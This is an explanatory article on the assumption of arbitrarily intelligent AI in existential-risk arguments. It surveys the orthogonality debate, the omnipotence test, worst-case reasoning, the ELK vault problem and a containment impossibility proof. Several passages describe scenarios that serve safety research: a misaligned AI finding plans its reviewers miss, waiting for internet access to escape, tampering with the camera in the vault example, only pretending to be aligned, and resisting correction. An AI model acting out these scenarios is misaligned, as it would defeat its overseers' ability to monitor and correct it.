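# Assuming arbitrarily intelligent AI in arguments about existential risk

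## What it means to assume arbitrary intelligence

The arbitrary-intelligence premise is the assumption that an artificial intelligence (AI) has as much cognitive ability as an argument requires. It appears in arguments that AI could pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. These arguments usually concern machines that outperform people, and many set no upper limit on how far. If someone objects that people would notice a machine's plan and stop it, a proponent can reply that a more intelligent machine would have hidden the plan better. Defenders treat the premise as a worst case that a safe design should survive. Critics answer that it relies on unstated claims about physics and society, or that nobody can test an argument in which the AI's ability can be raised to meet any objection.

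A related term, superintelligence, means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such an AI could still have limits, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating superintelligence with unlimited intelligence.

### The basic risk argument

Most versions of the case for existential risk from AI share a skeleton. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary from a research group that studies the future of AI, comes down to roughly these steps:

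1. At some point people will build superhuman AI, meaning systems that match or beat the best humans at nearly every task and clearly outdo them at some.
2. At least some of these systems will be goal-directed: they will systematically choose actions that make certain states of the world more likely.
3. The states of the world they favour will probably be as bad, by human lights, as extinction.
4. The systems will be able to bring those states about, or at least to take control of the future away from people.
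5. So, unless people make a special effort to prevent it, superhuman AI is likely to lead to a future about as bad as extinction.

The level of intelligence matters at steps 1, 3 and 4, and plays a different role in each. In step 1 it is a fairly modest threshold, set somewhere above the best humans.

Step 3 holds only if the level of intelligence doesn't matter. The usual support for this is the orthogonality thesis, stated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, making a machine more intelligent does not by itself make its goals kinder. A related idea, instrumental convergence, is that money, computing power and continued operation help with most goals, so machines with very different aims would all have reason to compete with people for the same things.

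Step 4 requires the AI to have enough ability to overcome human opposition. The arbitrary-intelligence premise matters most here, because if the ability assumed in step 1 is too little for step 4, the arguer can raise it.

Step 4 can also work without the premise. On the fast route AI Impacts describes, a system destroys humanity quickly, either because it is radically more capable than people or because minds only slightly better than ours could develop very destructive technologies. On the slow route, AI systems gradually accumulate money and influence because they are, on average, better at getting them. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for philosophers, add that there could be very many copies of a capable program, and that people might hand over power willingly, as an army might give AI control of its drones. Only the radically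 more capable system needs anything close to arbitrary intelligence. The other possibilities depend on assumptions about society instead. The slow route, for example, assumes that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs an advantage in everything else, and AI Impacts knows of no reason why it must.

AI Impacts calls the whole argument suggestive but not watertight, and says its success depends quantitatively on how much smarter the systems are, how easily they could do damage, and how far their goals are from ours. An argument that doesn't specify the level of intelligence leaves out the first of these quantities.

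### Four claims that are easy to run together

"AI could be vastly more intelligent than us" can mean at least four things.

Assuming arbitrary intelligence can be a claim about headroom, the gap between human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Headroom varies from task to task. AI Impacts gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where no machine can outplay a competent adult who follows the rules, because people can already play perfectly. Forks are a less contrived example. Most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end, so even a brilliant designer could add little. AI Impacts considers it an open question whether persuasion, military strategy or scientific research also have little headroom.

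The assumption can also mean that an AI's ability has no upper limit. This is a stronger claim than saying there is headroom above human ability. A chess program may be far better than any person and still have a skill ceiling, which is the best performance any agent could reach on a task given physics and the available information. In chess, that ceiling is perfect play.

Omnipotence is an even stronger assumption. It means that whatever the AI wants to happen, happens. Unlimited reasoning doesn't guarantee this. For example, a player of unlimited intelligence can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a careful opponent. A defender may reply that such a player would bribe the opponent or rewrite the rules. Perhaps it would, but bribery is a separate task with its own limit on what intelligence can achieve, and someone has to argue that this limit is high enough.

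The remaining claim is about when such AI will arrive. AI that vastly exceeds people might be possible but take three centuries to arrive. The best-known argument for an early arrival comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, and Bales and colleagues set out his 2010 version. It moves from human-level AI to AI that surpasses most humans ("AI+"), and then to AI far beyond the human level ("AI++"), with each stage following soon after the last unless something intervenes. The argument relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If I(t) is the intelligence at our disposal at time t and C(t) is the capacity to design such systems, the thesis is that C(t) = a × I(t) for some positive constant a.

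Bales and colleagues point out that this equation may not make sense, because it requires levels of intelligence to behave like real numbers, which can be multiplied. If levels can only be ranked, one system can be more intelligent than another but never twice as intelligent, and the thesis has no content. They add that even if the numbers exist, returns may diminish. The arbitrary-intelligence premise assumes less than Chalmers does, since "higher than any level you name" requires only a ranking with no top. A person can therefore reject the argument for a rapid explosion and still find the premise coherent. Accepting the premise gives no information about when such intelligence would arrive.

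### A design test and a forecast

The premise also serves two purposes, which are easier to distinguish with notation. Let d be a design for an AI system and its safeguards, and let c be a level of ability.

- Design test: is d safe at every level c?
- Forecast: there is a level c at which d is unsafe, and a system built to d will in fact reach it.

A design fails the test if it is unsafe at just one level of intelligence, even if no machine ever reaches that level. The forecast is true only if the design fails the test and a further claim about what will happen is also true. A design can therefore fail the test even if the forecast is false.

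The design test can be worth running even when the forecast is false. Suppose, for example, that a four-digit code, one of 10,000, protects a room, and a guard changes the code every hour. A program trying to get in can try c different codes an hour. Call the lock safe if the chance of a break-in is at most 1% an hour. The lock is then safe only if c is at most 100, so it fails the design test. Suppose also that no program will ever manage more than 60 tries an hour. Then the chance of a break-in never exceeds 0.6% an hour, and the forecast that the lock will be unsafe is false.

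The owner has still learned from the test that the room is safe mainly because the program is slow, and hardly at all because of the lock. If the lock instead shuts down after three wrong codes until the guard's next visit, the chance of a break-in is at most 0.03%, however fast the program is. That design passes the test, and the owner no longer has to predict correctly how fast future programs will be.

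It is a mistake to move from the first use to the second without further argument. Showing that a safeguard would fail against a sufficiently capable AI does not by itself show that people are in danger. That conclusion also requires a reason to think that AI will become that capable, under the conditions the argument assumes, before anyone replaces the safeguard.

### From Laplace to Bostrom

The idea of an intellect without limits is older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined one that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at a single instant, and that could carry out all the calculations. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace used this intellect to illustrate determinism. He made two separate assumptions about it, unlimited calculation and complete data, and the best-known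 scientific reply, from chaos theory, challenges the second.

The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to machines in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition sets a minimum for the machine's ability but no maximum. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

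Two essays from May 2008 assumed a much higher level of intelligence. *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent writers on AI risk, is a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one a second, and over a month and a half they transmit about four million bits, which encode a picture from another universe. A new picture arrives every ten years, and from a handful of them scientists work out much of that universe's physics. Its inhabitants, who think far more slowly, are running Earth as a simulation. The humans eventually escape their control, in what is three days for the aliens. The moral is that a superintelligence would be to us what those humans are to the aliens.

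Yudkowsky then concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. He grants that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from finite data, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he denies that this limit is anywhere near human performance. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also bounded but would still overwhelm a flame-retardant suit. He would like to add that no mind will ever come close to using its data with full efficiency, but he holds back because he doesn't trust his ability to set limits on a superintelligence. His hesitation illustrates the arbitrary-intelligence premise, which treats not knowing where the limit is as a reason to argue as if there were none.

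In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist, grants that an AI could infer solid objects in three dimensions from a few frames of video, and soon constant acceleration, but argues that gravity would be much harder to infer. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. On video the apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To infer gravity anyway, the AI would have to suppose that an enormous unseen mass lay below the picture, when a camera aboard an accelerating spaceship would explain the frames just as well. titotal also discloses that the post's images of the apple and the grass are computer graphics, made without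 any theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be among the hypotheses, and titotal acknowledges this weaker reading but argues against a stronger one. A mind with unlimited time might well list Einstein's equations among its hypotheses, but titotal shows that three frames give it no good reason to prefer them, and more intelligence does not supply the missing measurement. *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reprints a summary of the essay that makes a much smaller claim, that one or two frames could yield principles on the order of Galileo's, such as constant acceleration. This is close to what titotal concedes.

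The second essay, Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), appeared a day later. It says that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky draws a longer line, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein bunched at the left, and planet-sized brains and the galactic minds of science fiction far to the right. His evidence for the bunching is that all humans share nearly the same brain design. He admits that he has no evidence for the far right of the line and calls this part of his case the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, though he thinks the fiction helps people to imagine worlds unlike their own.

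Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the subject its standard vocabulary, is more restrained on this point. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind whose cognitive abilities far exceed those of people "in virtually all domains of interest". This implies that there is a lot of room above human ability in many domains at once, but the definition doesn't mention omnipotence or a date. A machine could meet it even if there were a limit to how skilled it could become in every domain.

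### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Critics could also judge the risk argument against Bostrom's definition. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They are willing to accept each premise on its own, but they object that each is true of a different notion of intelligence.

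The first premise, they argue, is about general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The second premise looks false if it is about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, so a mind far better than ours at everything should be able to do the same. If the first premise is about instrumental intelligence, the danger seems to go away. Programs such as AlphaGo already play the board game Go better than anyone alive, but they threaten nobody because they act only within the game.

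To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about more than the game itself. It would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that a bribe would secure a win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out that killing everyone would help it win couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI can consider changing its goal but will rarely do so. A mathematician who has long defended the risk argument, he holds that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. In his example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It judges both options by its present goal, so it chooses whichever leads to more paperclips, and in nearly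 every case that means keeping the goal it has. An exception would be if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal, and promised a vast number of them if it did. It would then change, because changing would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström gives a similar answer about the thoughts that the Go program supposedly cannot have. The program can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but it concludes that it does not, because for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer games won. Häggström compares the statement that killing all humans has negative utility to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, since greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false statements.

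Häggström acknowledges that his defence fails if three things are all true: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it held, the paperclip machine would give up its goal, and he concedes that his defence is circular to that extent, because it assumes that final goals are stable. He doubts that all three claims are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe without bringing it to zero. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality called for as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might replace people with something that feels pleasure more efficiently.

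The charge of equivocation looks weak after this exchange, and Bales and colleagues weaken it further by dropping the disputed word. They observe that step 4 depends on a system being very capable at tasks useful for gaining power, and they suggest calling this "supercapability", which does not imply wisdom. They also note that, historically, people with full general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity, and their own reflection did not dissuade them.

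That last reply works best for machines not much more intelligent than we are, because its evidence comes from humans. Nobody has observed what a mind does with its goals when it exceeds Einstein by as much as Einstein exceeds a mouse. Häggström's paperclip argument is meant to hold at any level of intelligence, but it assumes that goals are stable, which is the point in dispute. Someone who assumes greater intelligence to secure step 4 therefore has less evidence for step 3.

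## The omnipotence test and the reasons for worst-case premises

In one version of the design test, Yudkowsky asks programmers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it (*Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated in April 2016). If their code would then lead to disaster, he argues, they have written a program that in some sense wants to hurt them but lacks the means. He asks why anyone would use a computer that way when they could write different code.

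An AI passes if it keeps doing what its makers intended, or at least avoids catastrophe, or fails safely. The last option makes the test more reasonable than it sounds. Yudkowsky accepts that perhaps no design could use unlimited power well, or even safely. But he thinks a program that suddenly became omnipotent should be able to detect that something very strange had happened and suspend itself, which would count as passing.

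### Why a failure at an absurd level might matter

Yudkowsky defends the test with an analogy. Suppose NASA discovered that if four planets lined up, its code would crash and a rocket's engines would explode. The engineers would call this a major bug even if the planets wouldn't line up for another hundred years, because correct software doesn't blow up the rocket, and a failure in one peculiar case suggests that the code mishandles some more general case. Luke Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made a similar comparison a few years earlier. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he compared building AI to be safe from the ground up with writing autopilot software, though he called the analogy imperfect.

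Engineers don't treat every failure under extreme conditions as a bug. Any bridge will collapse under enough weight, so its designers state a maximum load and add a margin. Yudkowsky is worried about programs that, unlike a bridge, would search for the conditions that make them fail. He says that if an AI is searching for a way to harm people or get round a security measure, its design already has a bug, even if everyone expects the search to fail. The bug is there at any level of ability, and imagining the AI as omnipotent just makes it easier to see.

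Yudkowsky concludes that guesses about an AI's limits shouldn't be "load-bearing premises" in the case for its safety. For example, programmers who watch their AI for unexpected gains in power and keep a pause button at hand are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. This may well be true, but Yudkowsky would rather have an AI that detects its own new abilities and pauses until a programmer approves their use. For the same reason, he prefers lists of permitted plans to lists of forbidden ones. If the AI suddenly discovers a million new options, a list of forbidden plans will miss most of them, but a list of permitted plans will exclude them all until someone extends it.

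No barrier can pass the omnipotence test. Even the earlier lock, which shuts down after three wrong codes, is useless against a program that knows every fact, because that program knows the code. So only an AI that doesn't try to get in can pass. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction instead of resisting it, and Yudkowsky presents his rule against harmful searches as part of the motivation for studying corrigibility. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee corrigibility at every level of ability, so passing the test remains an open research problem.

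Yudkowsky still sees a role for barriers. In his procedure, designers first assume that every barrier will fail and make the AI harmless anyway. They then assume that they failed to make it harmless, and add barriers that would hold against an AI with realistic powers that has to obey the laws of physics. For example, designers whose AI doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world might still put its hardware inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and check that there are no phone masts nearby. He calls it reasonable to estimate an agent's actual capabilities when this supports such precautions.

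The test examines only the top of the scale, so it can miss a design that is safe there but unsafe lower down. For example, an AI that sincerely tries to keep patients alive would never prescribe a fatal combination of drugs if it knew everything, but with ordinary knowledge it sometimes might. A commenter in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) finds it a useful simplification to consider only superintelligence, which can take over the world almost by definition. But the commenter also worries that people who think about nothing else may overlook a much less intelligent system with one crucial ability, such as hacking skill good enough for a single attack to snowball into a takeover.

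### Gaps in ability between AI systems

Yudkowsky published the test on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked whether a system with many parts has to stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He agreed that this would be a nice property but thought it ambitious. He didn't expect one AI to get far ahead of the rest without being noticed by the AI systems that design new ones. Whether to prepare for such a gap therefore seemed to him to depend on how plausible large gaps are, which is an empirical question.

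Christiano also anticipated a reply in the spirit of the test, that if a design fails when the gap is large enough, we have no good reason to trust that the real gap is small enough. He didn't find this compelling when people can say fairly precisely how small the gap needs to be.

Yudkowsky replied with an emphatic yes. If a system becomes dangerous when subsystem A gets much smarter than subsystem B, he wrote, its designers should have made it detect this and then limit A or shut down. He asked Christiano what mechanism would keep such a lopsided system safe. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had only said such a system was unlikely, not that it was safe.

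The question matters for any scheme in which one AI checks another, such as debate between AI systems. The two positions are closer than they sound. To detect that A is too far ahead, the system needs a threshold for A's lead and a way to measure that lead. Christiano thinks a precise threshold already answers much of the worry. Yudkowsky adds an automatic shutdown if A exceeds it, which seems worth having. But the system's safety then depends on measuring ability, which his own rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

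### Six reasons to assume the worst

People adopt worst-case premises for several largely unrelated reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes six. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested that they answer two questions: when should people believe that things will go badly, and when should they concentrate on bad cases? A forecast requires a reason to believe that the bad case will happen, while a design test requires only a reason to concentrate on it. None of the six reasons supports a forecast that AI will become arbitrarily intelligent, and only two clearly support assuming arbitrary intelligence as a design test.

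Shlegeris begins with situations in which something is optimising against you. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss, even if most of its possible proposals are harmless. This supports the design test, because an adversary that searches deliberately can exploit a safeguard's worst gap. It also gives a reason to expect the AI to take a harmful option if one exists and the AI can find it. How well the AI can search remains open, and Shlegeris says a sceptic can answer that the harmful actions are too hard for any adversary to find.

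He also gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the most extreme version, in which an AI becomes so intelligent during training that it uses unknown physics to escape from a computer with no network connection. He thinks a misaligned AI would more likely wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, which they will want to do early to make money from it.

Another reason for pessimism is that most of the possibilities may be bad even though nothing is searching for the bad ones. Shlegeris's example is a claim by Hubinger and colleagues that there are more paths to an AI that only pretends to be aligned than to one that robustly is. The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. It doesn't search for models that would kill people, so if half of the models it might find were aligned, Shlegeris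 says, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. This reason can support a forecast about an AI's goals, but it doesn't support assuming that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent.

Shlegeris thinks that researchers often confuse these two arguments, and he wrote the post after catching himself doing it. To see the difference, suppose that one in 1,000 of the models that training could produce is misaligned and would pass every check. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the risk is 0.1%.

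Suppose instead that the AI is already misaligned and has 1,000 plans for causing harm, of which its reviewers would catch all but one. If the AI can examine k plans before it acts, and would recognise the one that works, its chance of finding that plan is k/1,000. An AI that can examine only one plan has a 0.1% chance, and an AI that can examine all of them is certain to find it. The arbitrary-intelligence premise sets k at 1,000. High values of k are worth worrying about because the AI is searching for a plan that works, but the actual value is unknown.

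The clearest support for the design test is the wish to solve a problem as generally as possible. A method that works under pessimistic assumptions should also work in easier situations, while the converse often fails. Researchers may therefore assume that countries won't coordinate on AI, or that nobody can inspect a model's internal workings, without believing either. Shlegeris keeps a pessimistic assumption only as long as nobody has convinced him that it makes the problem impossible. Assuming omnipotence is hard to reconcile with this condition, since an omnipotent AI can defeat every barrier by definition.

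Shlegeris's next reason concerns where effort does the most good. He supposes that the chance of success is a logistic function of the difference between the progress people make on alignment, a, and the difficulty of the problem, h:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − h))

The slope of this curve is P(1 − P), so a little extra progress helps most when P is 50%. The slope there is 0.25, compared with about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good. Someone who thinks success is likely should therefore work on situations somewhat worse than they expect, and someone who thinks failure is likely should work on better ones. This can justify assuming a more capable AI than one expects. But if more intelligence makes the problem harder, the chance of success against an arbitrarily intelligent AI may be close to zero, and extra work on that case would achieve very little. This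 reason therefore counts against assuming unlimited intelligence. A full comparison would also need to consider how probable each situation is and how many people already work on it.

Shlegeris calls preventing many individually unlikely failures "Murphyjitsu". He doesn't expect a terrorist to join the people who label an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. That is a good reason to take small risks seriously. It has no bearing on whether to assume an AI is arbitrarily intelligent, because someone can poison training data however stupid the AI is.

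The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. This might justify more pessimism about whether safety work will finish on time, but it doesn't support any claim about how intelligent AI will become. AI developers are prone to the same fallacy, so if anything, very capable AI would arrive later than they expect.

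### What cryptographers assume

Shlegeris illustrates the case for generality with cryptographers, who ask how two people can communicate privately if an eavesdropper reads everything they send. If someone objects that nobody is really spying on all their messages, the cryptographer can agree and keep working on the problem. Either the pessimistic assumption leads to a method that also works in easier cases, or the cryptographer learns that people need some other way to stop anyone reading their messages.

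The eavesdropper in this example has unlimited access to the messages but not unlimited intelligence. Shlegeris mentions public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. In principle, anyone can calculate the private key from the public one. The method is secure only because this would take far too long, and an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could do it at once. So this standard example of worst-case thinking depends on a guess about what the adversary can't work out, the sort of premise Yudkowsky wants to keep out of the case for an AI's safety.

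A cipher with a 128-bit key shows how much difference the assumption makes. The key is a string of 128 zeros and ones that both parties share and can use for long messages. There are 2^128 such keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A computationally unbounded attacker, who has no limits on computing time or memory, could try them all immediately. This attacker could also tell which key is right if the message is in English and longer than about 40 letters, because usually only the correct key turns such a message into readable text.

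The one-time pad has no such weakness. Its key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. Suppose the message is HOLD and the key is QXTB. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, add each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and go back to A after Z. The result is XLEE. The attacker can try all 456,976 four-letter keys, and QXTB does indeed turn XLEE back into HOLD. But SDNA turns it into FIRE, and every other four-letter text also has exactly one key that produces it. Since all the keys were equally likely, an attacker who thought beforehand that HOLD had a 70% chance of being the message should still think so afterwards. In symbols, for every message m and ciphertext c,

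P(m | c) = P(m)

More computing power doesn't help an attacker break a one-time pad, because the ciphertext alone doesn't contain the information that the attacker needs. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the pad is secure in this sense, which cryptographers call information-theoretic security.

To send one gigabyte with a one-time pad, the two parties must already have secretly shared a gigabyte of random key, which is 62.5 million times as long as a 128-bit key and can never be reused. Most people reasonably accept the weaker guarantee of an ordinary key, which is secure only against attackers with limited computing power, because they can easily add a large safety margin. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. No AI developer knows of a similarly small addition that would reliably double the intelligence an AI needs to get past a safeguard.

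Even the one-time pad fails the omnipotence test, since an attacker who knows every fact knows the key. Shannon's proof allows the attacker unlimited calculation but assumes that the key stays secret, so it offers no protection if a clerk is bribed to copy the key. Unlike cryptographers, who don't build the eavesdropper, AI developers build the system that they may have to defend against, so they can try to build one that isn't an adversary. The cryptographic analogy is therefore a better argument for stating exactly what an adversary can do than for assuming that it can do everything.

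### Christiano's worst case

Christiano's own research used a pessimistic premise much weaker than omnipotence. In *My research methodology* (2021), he looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in what he calls egregious misalignment, where his AI strategically deceives him and resists his attempts to correct it. The methods must also be competitive, so that developers who use them don't fall behind those who don't. He alternates between thinking of a method and thinking of a story in which it fails. The story can be unlikely, but it can't contradict what he knows about the world.

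That requirement led Christiano to revise one of his stories, in which an AI predicts events by simulating the world in terms of atoms and so never needs the concepts that people use. He noticed that this was impossible as he had told it, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. He then found that the AI posed the same problem if it used a rougher model that was still alien to people, so he kept the revised story. Someone who assumed arbitrary intelligence could have skipped this step by saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way. Christiano leans towards assuming capable AI, since he dismisses stories that depend on the model being too weak, but he still has to describe what the AI does.

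Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) present the method as a game in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A builder proposes a way of training an AI, and a breaker describes a case in which it would go wrong. The builder can then argue that the case is implausible or propose something else.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict the video, so the builder wants to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows.

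The builder's obvious approach is to train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. The breaker replies that two reporters would do equally well on those cases: one that translates what the AI knows into human terms, and one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers only when the AI does something that people can't follow, which is when an honest answer matters most. The builder loses the round because nobody can show that training would produce the honest reporter.

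In the next round, a person operates the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. The operator supplies the correct answers for training, so a reporter that imitates the observer is now penalized. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks for every flaw a person could think of. This reporter does well in training but misses an attack based on facts about transistors that no human knows.

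The breaker's first version of this reporter reasoned perfectly from everything people know. Christiano and colleagues point out that this would take an intractable amount of computation, and they replace that version with one that does the best it can. The omnipotence test would have allowed the perfect version. In their game, the AI has to know something people don't, but it doesn't have to know everything, and its computing power is limited.

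Those limits also make the builder's job harder. The builder might train AI assistants to teach people everything that the vault's AI knows. The breaker answers that this could take far more computation than training the vault's AI, which would make the method uncompetitive. That objection would disappear if computation were unlimited. A limit on resources can rule out a defence as well as an attack, so assuming unlimited ability is not always the most pessimistic choice.

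In other respects the standard is as severe as Yudkowsky's. To keep the analysis simple, Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, though they accept that a real AI would be messier. Because the assumption is logically and physically possible, they require a training method to work under it, however unlikely it is. They fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to develop another, so they want one that works however far developers scale up their models.

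A commenter on *My research methodology* described this standard as stricter than typical-case thinking, which is satisfied once failure no longer seems the most likely outcome, but less strict than what the commenter called ordinary paranoia, which is satisfied only when nobody can find a logically and physically possible failure. Christiano answered that he doesn't see a sharp line between his standard and ordinary paranoia, and that it is fine if the most plausible failure anyone can think of becomes less plausible over time. His method relies on the word "plausible", so people can disagree about when a story should count.

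Christiano doesn't demand worst-case guarantees for everything. He said that his gut reaction to a bridge that stays up even in the worst case would be to ask why that should be possible. Code that searches for ingenious ways to kill its author seems different to him, because it suggests that the author made an avoidable mistake. Yudkowsky calls such a search a bug for a similar reason. This is more an intuition that programmers can avoid the mistake than an argument that they can.

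He put the chance of finding a method that survives his standard at 25–50%, and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns. He thought even failure would probably identify some simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. The vault problem was still open when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to work on it. ARC reported in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that for every training method it had considered, it could describe a case in which the AI would give plainly wrong answers to simple questions despite knowing better. It added that such cases may or may not come up in practice.

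## Two formal models with unlimited computing power

To prove a theorem about a very capable AI, researchers have to state exactly what is unlimited, as cryptographers do when they assume an unlimited eavesdropper. They usually treat the AI as a program with no limit on its time or memory. Researchers have used such models to argue both that nobody can contain a superintelligence and that a judge with modest abilities could supervise one.

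### The containment proof

The argument against containment comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). An expanded version later appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Synced, 2021).

In Alfonseca and colleagues' model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and then acts on the world according to the output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. They first grant that someone has written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. The remaining task is to predict harm, which requires a checker, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines in finite time whether running R on D would harm people, for every program and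 every input.

No such checker can exist, because it would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no general method can do this. If a program called Halts could always give the right answer, someone could write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. Given its own text, Contrary would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so Halts cannot exist.

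Alfonseca and colleagues get from halting to harm in a few steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. While T runs, it has no contact with the outside world.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it harms nobody.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops on I:

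   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I

5. Since T and I could be anything, the checker solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could settle the conjecture by checking whether the corresponding HaltHarm is dangerous.

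### What the proof leaves open

This proof does not need the premise that AI is arbitrarily intelligent. HaltHarm might be a few lines long, and Alfonseca and colleagues require only that a superintelligence be able to simulate any other program. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber can do this. The theorem therefore applies to office software as much as to superintelligence.

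Unlimited memory, on the other hand, is essential. A machine with 100 bits of memory and no further input has 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Running it for that long would show which. For real computers, such checks are therefore possible in principle but can take absurdly long.

The theorem also concerns a single checker that is right about every program, so people can still be right about a particular program or a large family of them. One example is the busy beaver, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify one for every size. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved, so nobody knew whether the five-state record holder,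 which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that it was.

Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, for tasks such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they say, would be written in a language that can express any computation, would have powerful sensors, and would take the whole state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because a language that can express very difficult programs can also express easy ones, such as a harmless program that prints "hello" and stops.

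Their claims about the world are better supported. Nobody can verify what a large AI system would do to society, partly because harm has no formal definition and partly because the world is hard to predict. But both difficulties would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

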